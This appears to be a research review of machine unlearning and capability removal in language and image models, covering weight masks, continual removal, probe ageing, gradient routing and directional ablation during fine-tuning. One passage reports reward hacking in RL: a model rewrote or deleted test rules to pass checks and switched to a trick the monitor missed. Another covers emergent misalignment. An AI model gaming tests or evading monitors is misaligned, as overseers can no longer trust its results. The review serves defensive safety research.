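To isolate the effect of the mask, Mansi and colleagues built SalUn++, which keeps SalUn's noise-based score but recomputes it at every step.

| Method | Mask | Steps | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Fixed, noise-based | 1,300 | 2 |
| SalUn++ | Recomputed, noise-based | 900 | 6 |
| TRuST, penalising sensitivity | Recomputed, CLIP-based | 60 | 0.25 |
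| TRuST, penalising the count | Recomputed, CLIP-based | 100 | 0.72 |

Recomputing the mask cut the number of steps by 31% but tripled the running time, because each step took about 24 seconds instead of 5.5. It also did less damage to related concepts. TRuST improved on SalUn++ by much more, but it uses a different score and different objectives. The main ablations don't include a run of TRuST with the mask from its first step held fixed, which is needed to measure how much recomputing the mask adds.

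Mansi and colleagues report that TRuST needs up to 22 times fewer steps than earlier methods, which matches the difference between TRuST's 60 steps and SalUn's 1,300. TRuST takes only 2.5 times fewer steps than CoGFD, an earlier method that fine-tunes the whole model in 150 steps.

They also report an attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that still make the model produce nudity after unlearning, up to 14 times lower. The figure probably comes from UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that optimises its prompts with full access to the model. It succeeded 17.6% of the time against MACE, the best earlier method, and 1.2% of the time against TRuST. With MMA-Diffusion, an attack that needs no access to the model, the rate fell only from 19.3% to 6.2%. In a separate test of numerical precision, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against TRuST 4.9% of the time even at full precision, which would make TRuST's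 advantage over MACE less than fourfold.

These attacks change the prompt, not the weights, so they don't test durability. Mansi and colleagues ran one relearning test, fine-tuning the unlearned model on 349 real nude images for 30 steps. The attack success rate on a standard set of prompts rose from 0.27% to 0.38%. This recovery is very small for training on the removed content itself, but the training was short. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who brought erased celebrities back by training on pictures of other people, used 1,000 steps in their main experiments. Mansi and colleagues didn't run the 30-step test on any other removal method, so we can't tell whether the recomputed mask limited the recovery.

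### Replacing part of the mask

A mask can also change gradually. In *Sculpting Memory*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) add up each weight's gradients during a warm-up phase and select the weights with the largest totals. During the removal, they drop a fraction of the selected weights every few steps and replace them with the same number of unselected weights, again choosing those with the largest totals.

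The fraction they replace at step t is

τ = (r/2) × (1 + cos(πt/T)),

where r is the starting fraction and T is the total number of steps. With 1,000 selected weights and r = 0.3, the method would replace 300 weights at the start, 150 halfway through and none at the end. The mask therefore explores early and then settles.

Accumulating gradients makes the selection less sensitive to a single unusual batch. It also makes the mask slower to reflect changes in the model, because a weight that mattered early keeps a large total after its current gradient has shrunk. The formula adds gradients with their signs, so a weight with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 gets a total of zero, even though it mattered both times.

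Li, Xiao and colleagues tested the method by removing ten classes of object from Stable Diffusion at once. A classifier still recognised the removed class in 8.4% of the images, compared with 22.6% after SalUn. The rate ranged from 0% for parachutes to 41% for garbage trucks. One version of ESD reached 0% on every class, but its images matched their prompts less well.

The loss also differed from SalUn's. It replaces each class with a broader one, so a request for a tench, for example, produces some other fish. The comparison with SalUn therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the changing mask. The comparison also covers only the result right after the removal, before any later training.

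### One removal request after another

People ask for their data to be deleted at different times, so a developer may have to run several removals in sequence, each starting from a model that earlier removals have changed. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, found that removing some of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark also lowered the probability of correct answers about authors who had not yet been removed.

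This partial forgetting can make the next removal change the model more abruptly. Gradient ascent takes steps proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the answer, so if an earlier removal lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the first steps of the next removal are four times as large.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier and two related datasets. If the classifier has already unlearned one dataset, unlearning the other for T steps changes its weights more than it would have from the original model, by at least

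T × C × √n,

where n is the number of examples and C is a positive constant that depends on the data. They measure the change by how much it shifts the classifier's scores on the data. The proof doesn't cover language models, but a test on TOFU gave a consistent result. When they matched the amount of forgetting, a series of five removals did more damage per removal than five separate removals that each started from the original model.

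Their method, ALKN, first fine-tunes the model on the forget set to strengthen the content, then subtracts the resulting change:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_strong − θ).

Here θ_strong stands for the weights after this strengthening, and λ sets how much of the change to subtract. ALKN also uses softer training targets for content that the model has partly forgotten. A mask limits which weights the fine-tuning can change, and each weight's score m changes during the process:

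m ← m + λ(Gᵤ × Gᵣ) − μM.

Gᵤ and Gᵣ are the weight's gradients for the forget loss and the retain loss. M is 1 if an earlier removal used the weight and 0 otherwise, so the last term favours fresh weights. ALKN also lowers the learning rate for weights it has used before.

The sign of the middle term is puzzling because it raises the score of weights for which the two gradients have the same sign. Subtracting the strengthened content moves these weights in a direction that raises both the forget loss and the retain loss. Wuerkaixi and colleagues say the mask should keep the retain loss low, which would require a minus sign. Either the printed formula contains an error or the rule favours weights it should avoid.

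The table shows results for the small language model Phi after five unlearning requests, each covering four TOFU authors. The overlap score measures how closely the model's answers about the removed authors match the correct ones. Wuerkaixi and colleagues treat a score of about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting.

| Method | Overlap with correct answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 0.985 | 0.524 |
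| ALKN | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| ALKN without the changing mask | 0.307 | 0.389 |
| ALKN without softer targets | 0.234 | 0.335 |
| ALKN without lower learning rates for used weights | 0.252 | 0.377 |
| WAGLE | 0.373 | 0.301 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.323 | 0.184 |

The changing mask seems to help preserve utility, but the version without it also removed slightly more than the full method, which may explain part of the difference in utility. The other two ablations are even harder to interpret for the same reason, because they removed much more than the full method did.

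ALKN locates each new target in the current model, but it doesn't look for an old target that has moved. Miao and Dobs found that a network could recover an ability partly in its original units. If removed content came back in the same way, ALKN's preference for fresh weights would steer a second removal away from some of the weights that held it. This is an inference from the formula, and Wuerkaixi and colleagues did not test removing the same content twice.

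### Accumulated drift in image generators

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed twelve artistic styles, or twelve kinds of object, one after another. The removed concepts mostly stayed removed, but the model quickly lost the ability to draw other things. After all twelve removals, it no longer produced meaningful images. *Sculpting Memory*'s method failed in the same way. Its mask adapts during each removal, but this did not prevent damage from accumulating across removals.

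To explain the collapse, Lee, Mai and colleagues measured the distance between the current weights and the original ones. The distance grew with each request when every removal started from the previous model, but stayed nearly constant when they started from the original weights and removed all the requested concepts together. The number of training steps doesn't explain the difference. After six concepts, both procedures had used 2,100 steps, but the sequential one had moved the weights much further.

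We would expect some growth from geometry alone. Twelve equally large updates would move the weights √12, or about 3.5, times as far as one update if their directions were unrelated, and twelve times as far if they all pointed the same way.

This "parameter drift" measures how far the weights have moved, not whether any concept has moved to different components. It still matters for localization because a ranking of weights is guaranteed to hold only while the weights stay close to their values when the ranking was made. A long series of removals can therefore make an old location less reliable, even without any other training.

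Lee, Mai and colleagues also calculated which weights in the current model mattered most to each new target, and changed only those. This reduced the distance and preserved more of the model's other abilities. Changing any small set of weights would also limit the distance, so the benefit may not depend on choosing the right ones. Of these general methods, removing each concept separately from the original model and merging the results preserved the most.

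They also found that the weights a removal changes are not a reliable guide to where a concept is located. Their main removal method teaches the model to draw a harmless replacement when a prompt names the target. Different targets with the same replacement produced very similar weight changes, so the changes reflected the replacement more than the target's location.

### Do the locating tools age?

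A sparse autoencoder (SAE) or probe fitted to one version of a model can fail on a later version even though the content is still there. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested this for SAEs over five generations of self-training, in which each model learned from text its predecessor generated. They used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, open language models with 160 million and about two billion weights. For comparison, they gave a second series of models the same amount of training on real text.

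An SAE from before the self-training reconstructed the activations less accurately with each generation, relative to the comparison models. In Gemma, layer 5 hardly changed, layer 12 changed moderately and layer 19 changed a lot. Updating the SAE on the new activations closed most of the reconstruction gap for both models.

In Pythia, the updated SAE was still less useful for finding particular content. Gupte and colleagues trained probes to recognise concepts from only the one, two or five most informative features, and these probes still did worse than in the comparison models. Probes that used all the features did about as well as in those models, so the information was still there but was less concentrated in individual features. In Gemma, updating the SAE repaired most of this loss, and other tests of the features gave mixed results.

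Good reconstruction is not enough, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 along the first of two perpendicular features. If updating the SAE rotates both features by 45 degrees, the concept has a strength of about 0.71 on each, ignoring signs. The two features still reconstruct it perfectly, but subtracting only one leaves half of the concept's strength in its original direction. Real SAEs are trained to use few active features, which discourages this spreading but doesn't rule it out.

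The experiment provides little evidence of how fast SAEs age under ordinary updates. Self-training damaged the models themselves, and by the fifth generation Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times that of its comparison model. Gupte and colleagues also report the extra loss compared with models trained on real text, which leaves out any ageing that both series shared. Chopra's finding that ordinary fine-tuning changed the strengths of many SAE features is more relevant to that question.

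Probes can age quickly too. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations. To recover it, Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a map between their activations:

h_old ≈ A × h_new + b.

Here A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Fitting the map requires no labels, and the map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost, so training had also stretched or mixed some directions. Dingeto cites concurrent work by Duan that reports the same loss and recovery of probe performance in models with two and seven billion weights.

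The map can also update a direction chosen for removal. If the old probe computed w · h_old, the new one computes (Aᵀw) · h_new, plus a constant. In two dimensions, if training turns the activations by 90 degrees, a probe that read the first coordinate might have to read the second instead. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that continually refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during fine-tuning, although that fine-tuning deliberately trained the model's activations against the probes.

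Realignment has limits. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations, then continued training without that requirement. New probes, fitted at each stage, identified the words with 99% accuracy at first, 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% for a model without the special training. The words had become hard to read with any linear probe, since even newly fitted ones failed.

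A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that an update has erased content. A researcher would first need to realign the old probe or fit a new one. If the new probe fails too, the content may be gone, or the model may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### A maintenance cycle after each update

These results suggest a procedure for checking a removal every time the model changes. The procedure is an inference from separate experiments, and none of these seven studies tests all of it on a model that has received ordinary updates after a removal.

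1. Test whether the removed content has returned, using several wordings and a short relearning run on a copy of the model.
2. Locate the content again in the current weights, after updating any SAE or probe used for the search.
3. Compare the new location with the old one.
4. If the content has returned, remove it from the new location.
5. Test the skills and knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

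The relearning run matters because a behavioural test may give little warning that a removed concept is returning. Lee, Mai and colleagues gradually blended the weights of an unlearned image generator with the original weights. For many concepts, the images stayed much the same until the blend crossed a threshold, then changed abruptly. A model could therefore move most of the way back to its original weights without showing the removed concept.

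Suppose the old and new searches each select 100 neurons, and the two lists share 40. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 different neurons, so the Jaccard index is 40/160 = 0.25. The old mask would cover only 40 of the 100 neurons the new search selected. If each search covered 10,000 neurons, two random lists of 100 would share one neuron on average, so an overlap of 40 would be far above chance.

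But repeated searches of an unchanged model can also disagree, as Méloux and colleagues found for circuits, so the overlap of 0.25 doesn't measure how much the content moved. The researcher should run the search several times on the same weights and use the overlap between those runs as a baseline.

The combination of the behavioural test and the overlap suggests what to do next:

| Content after the update | Overlap with the old location | Likely explanation | Next step |
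|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, and slow to relearn | Any | No clear sign of a return | Leave the weights alone |
| Absent, but quick to relearn | Any | Content may still be suppressed | Look for it in the retrained copy |
| Present | Similar to repeated searches | It returned in the same place | Change the removal method |
| Present | Clearly lower | It moved, or another route took over | Remove it from the new location |

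A ranking always has a top 100, even when the content is absent, so overlap is not informative in that case. TRuST's relative threshold has a similar problem. Running the same search for invented facts that the model never learned would show what a list of pure noise looks like.

### What the cycle costs

The cycle requires someone to keep the forget data, because testing, locating and removing all use it. This is awkward for privacy requests, since the developer would have to keep a record to check that the model no longer contains it. Wuerkaixi and colleagues assume that data from earlier requests is no longer available, which would rule out most of the cycle for those requests. TRuST can start its search from a concept's name, but a name may not be enough to find a private phone number or a set of technical facts.

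Suppressed content can also be hard to locate. In the simplest case, a score based on the probability P of the right answer is proportional to P(1 − P), so lowering P from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the score about 25 times smaller. The gradient of the usual training loss stays strong when P is low, but it may point to the components that suppress the answer, and setting those to zero would bring the answer back.

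TRuST has the same difficulty if it resumes after a removal. It scores weights using an image that the current model generates, and if the model no longer draws the concept, that image may reveal little about where the concept is stored. Strengthening the content in a copy of the model, as ALKN does before subtracting it, might produce a clearer signal. But the extra training could store the content in new components, so the search might find a location that this training created.

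Each extra removal can also damage the model. In the TOFU experiment, five rounds of NPO with retain training lowered utility from 0.524 to 0.184. Going back to the original weights and removing everything at once avoids some of the accumulated damage, but it takes longer as the list of requests grows. It also discards any useful updates made since the first removal, unless the developer repeats them. A developer who had to remove content with every monthly update would reach twelve rounds in a year, as many as it took to ruin the image generator. Removing the same content repeatedly may do less harm than removing twelve different concepts, but that would need to be tested separately.

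## Can harmful content be confined or blocked during training instead?

Developers can avoid having to find where a trained model stores harmful content by deciding the location before the model learns any. Ordinary training doesn't control where content is stored, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models are not organised in a way that suits surgical removal. Boglioni and colleagues controlled where content was stored in order to grade localization methods, but the same approach can also serve as a safeguard.

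### Gradient routing

The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Training normally sends gradients from the loss back through every connection in the network. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient on each connection by a number α that depends on the training example:

routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v,

where v is a point in the network and the sum runs over the points u that it feeds. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting α to 0 on a connection stops the example from teaching anything further back along it. The model still makes its predictions in the usual way, since only the backward pass changes.

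To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add spare neurons to the model and train it from scratch, routing chosen words from the forget set to those neurons. They then delete the neurons and fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

In their largest test, they trained a language model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 virology-related word pieces, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on WMDP's biology texts by 1.69, but it also damaged the model more broadly, raising the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. After they trained the model for 32 more steps on web text and 20 steps on two of the biology texts, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text. This gap suggests that the deleted neurons had held some biology knowledge, but the remaining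 0.18 is only about a ninth of the initial rise in biology loss. The biology loss was still 0.17 higher when they left the 20 routed word pieces out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those word pieces.

### Reserving heads and neurons

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. Before training, they reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the harmful topic. They trained their largest model, which had 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia and used biology as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

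What each piece of text can change depends on its label:

| Training text | Parts used for the prediction | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as harmful | All | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |

An automatic classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues treated a random 10% of the remaining text as harmless and the other 90% as unlabelled. Training on the harmless text taught the model to work without the reserved weights. When training ended, they set all the reserved weights to zero.

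Shilov and colleagues' method differs from Cloud and colleagues' mainly in where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues block the gradient partway through the network, which also changes the signal that reaches earlier layers. Some weights outside the reserved part can still learn from harmful text. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard those for the ordinary weights, so labelled harmful text cannot change those weights.

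### Harmful text without a label

A developer who can label harmful text could leave it out of the training data. Routing has an advantage over this only if it also works on unlabelled harmful text. Cloud and colleagues think it does, through an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the reserved part of the network. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

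The earlier two-unit model shows how this could work. Suppose unit A is reserved, unit B is ordinary, and their outputs should add up to 1. If labelled examples have already raised A to 0.9, an unlabelled example leaves an error of only 0.1. Both units get the same gradient, so each makes up half of that error. A ends at 0.95 and B at 0.05, and deleting A leaves 5% of the content. If the labelled examples had been filtered out and there were no A, the unlabelled example would have trained B to 1.

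Absorption depends on both units taking part in the prediction. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption with DEMix, an older design in which each text passes through only one specialised module per layer. In DEMix, unlabelled harmful text trained only the general module.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled content leaks into the ordinary weights. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the content to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure the leak, they calculated how much Spanish a normally trained model would need to reach the same loss, as a share of the unlabelled Spanish. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (word pieces), but after the deletion it predicted Spanish only as well as a normally trained model that had seen 965,000, a leak of 0.7%.

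Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. The leakage figures may be too low, though, because deleting part of a network can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to the relevant words, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments but not in the leakage measurements.

They also looked at gradients. Even without masking, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved weights than English text did, relative to the size of those weights. That fits the absorption account, but the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the gradients don't explain why so little Spanish ended up in them.

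### How long the removal lasts

A model trained on filtered data can serve as the reference model for judging how long unlearning lasts, because it never learned the content from the texts that were filtered out.

Shilov and colleagues compared Selective Gradient Masking with two filters on the Wikipedia data, which contained about 137 million biology tokens. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles. The strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain some biology. They also compared it with RMU, applied to a model trained on everything. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a normally trained model.

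| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used | Share of the original biology tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

After RMU, the model needed little retraining to recover its old knowledge, whereas the masked model needed about as much biology text as models that had never trained on the biology articles. The masked model resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same loss on general topics, it recovered in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

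The relearned biology probably did not return to the reserved neurons and heads, because components receive no gradient when all their incoming and outgoing weights are zero. Later training therefore has to store biology in the ordinary weights, and deleting the reserved part again would not remove it. Confinement lasts only as long as the developer keeps labelling and masking the training data, so if a customer fine-tunes the finished model on biology, the knowledge can end up anywhere in the model.

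Half of the text in this test was biology, so it does not cover benign fine-tuning, which Shilov and colleagues didn't test. Filtering and masking should hold up well under benign fine-tuning because they leave less hidden content for it to expose.

Masking also weakens knowledge that the model is meant to keep. On general topics, the masked model did only as well as a normal model trained with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it matched a normal model trained with 38% less compute, compared with 7% less for the weak filter and 67% less for the strict one. The method's main attraction is that it removed slightly more biology than either filter while preserving more neighbouring knowledge than the strict filter.

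Filtering also removes harmless text on neighbouring topics. In a 2025 study cited by Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resist hostile fine-tuning better than models unlearned after training. To catch 98% of the hazardous biology, however, their classifier removed more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was hazardous.

### Larger models with several modules

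*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to five billion weights. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. The subjects in the main experiments were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a subject's modules removes that subject, and any combination can be deleted, so a single training run with four subjects yields 16 versions of the model.

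The confinement is looser than in Selective Gradient Masking. During training, virology text always updates the virology module and updates the shared weights about half the time. Updating the shared weights improves the model but also stores some virology knowledge in them.

Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 on a topic means the model predicts text on that topic as well as a normally trained model did after 80% of its training. The table gives their results for small models trained on children's stories, before and after 75 steps of fine-tuning on the removed topics. A normal model has a ratio of 1, and the last column shows what share of the gap to 1 the fine-tuning closed.

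| Method | General topics | Removed topics | After fine-tuning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Filtering, then removable LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. Fine-tuning undid most of its effect, whereas GRAM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The pattern was the same in a model with 800 million weights trained on the four real subjects.

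For the LoRA row, Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each sensitive topic through a separate adapter, which they could delete afterwards. The adapters' lower scores on the removed topics partly reflect a weaker model, but at larger scales this simple procedure matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did. If the labels are complete, there may therefore be little need to route gradients during pretraining.

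GRAM handled incomplete labels better than filtering or the adapters did. When Roland and colleagues withheld a random half of the labels from a model with 400 million weights, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Randomly missing labels are the easy case. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as unusual descriptions of a dangerous method, and a module trained without labelled examples of that kind may not absorb it.

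Resistance to fine-tuning also grew with model size, but the test was relatively weaker for larger models. Roland and colleagues always fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject. Judging by the proportions in their training data, that was roughly 22% of what the smallest model had originally seen on a subject and 0.2% of what the largest had. They also ran the two largest sizes only once. The bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones despite their lower ratio, as Roland and colleagues note in a separate summary.

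They leave open how instruction tuning would affect the separation. This matters for durability because almost every deployed model is instruction-tuned after pretraining. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not applied GRAM to any production model, and warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

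### Routing during later training

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, moved the method to a later stage of training. They targeted reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. They froze a pretrained model and added two adapters, one for wanted behaviour and one for unwanted behaviour. An automatic monitor checked each of the model's attempts at a task. Flagged attempts updated only the adapter for unwanted behaviour, and all others updated both. The model also practised separately with only the adapter for wanted behaviour switched on. After training, they deleted the adapter for unwanted behaviour.

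In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, solved number puzzles and returned its answers with a test that checked them. The model could cheat by rewriting the test, and the monitor caught only replacement tests that always passed. When Ward and colleagues penalised the flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but learned to delete one of the test's rules instead, on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the full model used the detectable trick on up to 38% of attempts, and deleting the adapter reduced all cheating to nearly zero. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

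This success is a weak test of absorption. The model had already found an easy trick, so it rarely tried the undetectable ones, which left little unlabelled cheating to absorb. In smaller exploratory experiments, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

They also trained a model with 32 billion weights on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions had labels. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained with every cheating session filtered out cheated on about 30%. The result is striking, but it comes from a single training run, and a test that changes only the prompt does not measure durability. An adapter can also hold only what the model learns while the adapter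 is in place, so anything harmful from pretraining stays in the frozen model.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Instead of reserving weights, a developer can stop fine-tuning from using an unwanted direction in activation space. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this method, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe CAFT and compare it with their own alternative in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*.

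CAFT first finds directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. One version gets candidate directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and another gets them from a sparse autoencoder. CAFT then uses labels to choose which candidates to block. During fine-tuning, it projects the chosen directions out of the activations on every pass. Later layers then receive no signal along those directions, so training cannot lower the loss by strengthening that signal.

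The test case was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Here the task was writing insecure code, and the model had 32 billion weights. The aim was for the model to learn the task without the wider misbehaviour, so a high score in the last column counts as success.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code when asked for code |
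|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with an autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, gradients only, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, gradients only, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with PCA prevented most of the misalignment but lowered task performance by nine points. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues seem to have taken the two CAFT results from the earlier work, so differences in training may explain part of the gap between those results and the other rows.

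CAFT chooses its directions before fine-tuning changes the weights. Those directions might go out of date, as Dingeto's probes did within 1,500 training steps. The two rows for a labelled direction look like evidence of this. In those runs, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed the direction from the gradients and left the activations alone. Misalignment stayed low for one epoch and returned in the second. They suggest that the model had found new directions for it, but they did not measure where those directions were. Their own method, GRASP, also keeps its directions fixed throughout training, and misalignment did not return even after three epochs. The initial choice of direction may therefore matter more than keeping it up to date.

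Lifting the ablation creates a separate risk, because the finished model receives signals that were absent during fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning updates a weight matrix W only on inputs x with no component along the blocked direction v, each update has the form gxᵀ, and

(gxᵀ)v = g(x·v) = 0.

The layer's response to v therefore stays as it was before fine-tuning, if we ignore the normalisation between layers and any weight decay. This may not hold for LoRA, which adds a product BA to W. A starts out random, so it usually responds to v from the beginning. Training B can then change what the layer does with v, even though v never appeared in training, and the effect shows up only when the ablation ends. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not compare the same fine-tuned model with the ablation on and off.

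### Reading the direction from the weight update

GRASP needs no labels because it learns what to block from a trial run:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each ΔW, which consists of an input direction v that the change responds to and an output direction u that it writes.
3. Discard the trial model and start again from the original weights.
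4. Fine-tune as before, but remove that pattern from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern g contains. For a two-by-two matrix with u = v = (1, 0), the pattern is the top-left entry. A gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3).

The method assumes that the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a persona shared by all the examples pushes every gradient the same way, whereas a complex task pushes in many different ways. If S is the average strength of the persona's push, T is the strength of the task's average push, and the task spreads evenly over r patterns, they prove that the match between the strongest pattern and the persona is at least

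1 − 2T/(S√r),

apart from sampling error. With S ten times T and r = 25, the match is at least 0.96. With S equal to T, the guarantee drops to 0.6. It fails altogether for a task that is itself the hazard, such as fine-tuning on virology, because there the strongest pattern may simply be the lesson.

With GRASP, a model trained on insecure code kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning and gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. The true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as about 0.4%, so GRASP's lead over CAFT with PCA is small on misalignment and clearer on task performance. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. In another smaller model, trained on right-leaning financial posts, it reduced the drift towards right-leaning answers on other political topics by a little over half.

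GRASP stops one round of fine-tuning from making the model rely more on the unwanted concept, but leaves in place whatever the pretrained model already represents of it. Each later round would need its own trial run and projection, and a customer who fine-tuned the model on similar data without them could bring the misalignment back.

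## Can removal be made to last without tracking the target?

Tracking requires a new search after every update, and confinement requires control over the training. A developer who releases a model can use neither method once customers start to fine-tune it, so the removal itself has to resist later training, including training the developer never sees.

### Moving the weights far from the original

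Siddiqui and colleagues compared unlearned image classifiers with a retrained one. They worked mainly with ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million weights that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Their forget set was 500 untypical airplanes out of 50,000 training pictures. A model recognises a typical airplane picture even if it wasn't trained on that picture, so removing typical pictures would have had no measurable effect.

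The researchers ran each removal method for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned the model for ten more on the retain set alone. During this fine-tuning, accuracy on the forget set climbed from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. SCRUB, random labelling and Circuit Breakers (which pushes the activations on the forget set away from their original values) all failed this test. Accuracy on the forget set recovered less when the fine-tuning used pictures the model had never seen, so reusing old training data seems to be especially risky.

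They then looked for properties that predict this recovery before any later training. One is the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ:

d = √(Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²).

The three methods above had moved the weights only a little, and methods that moved them further generally held up better. This distance was a more reliable predictor than the other property, linear mode connectivity. To measure connectivity, the researchers blended two models as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ and tested the blends for α from 0 to 1. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original model and the retrained one, but not between the original and the SCRUB model, so training could move the SCRUB model back towards the original weights without passing through a region where the model works badly.

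Siddiqui and colleagues turned this finding into new removal methods. One minimises

retain loss − λ × d,

where λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights away from the original. Another, weight distortion, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. For 11 million weights, the noise alone gives a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. Neither method uses the forget set. Both disturb everything the model has learned and then teach it only what should stay, which makes them a kind of partial retraining.

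The table compares weight distortion with an older method that trains on the retain set while a penalty shrinks all the weights.

| Method | Epochs of removal | Forget set after removal | Forget set after retain-set training | Test accuracy after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the weights | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Shrinking the weights | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
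| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

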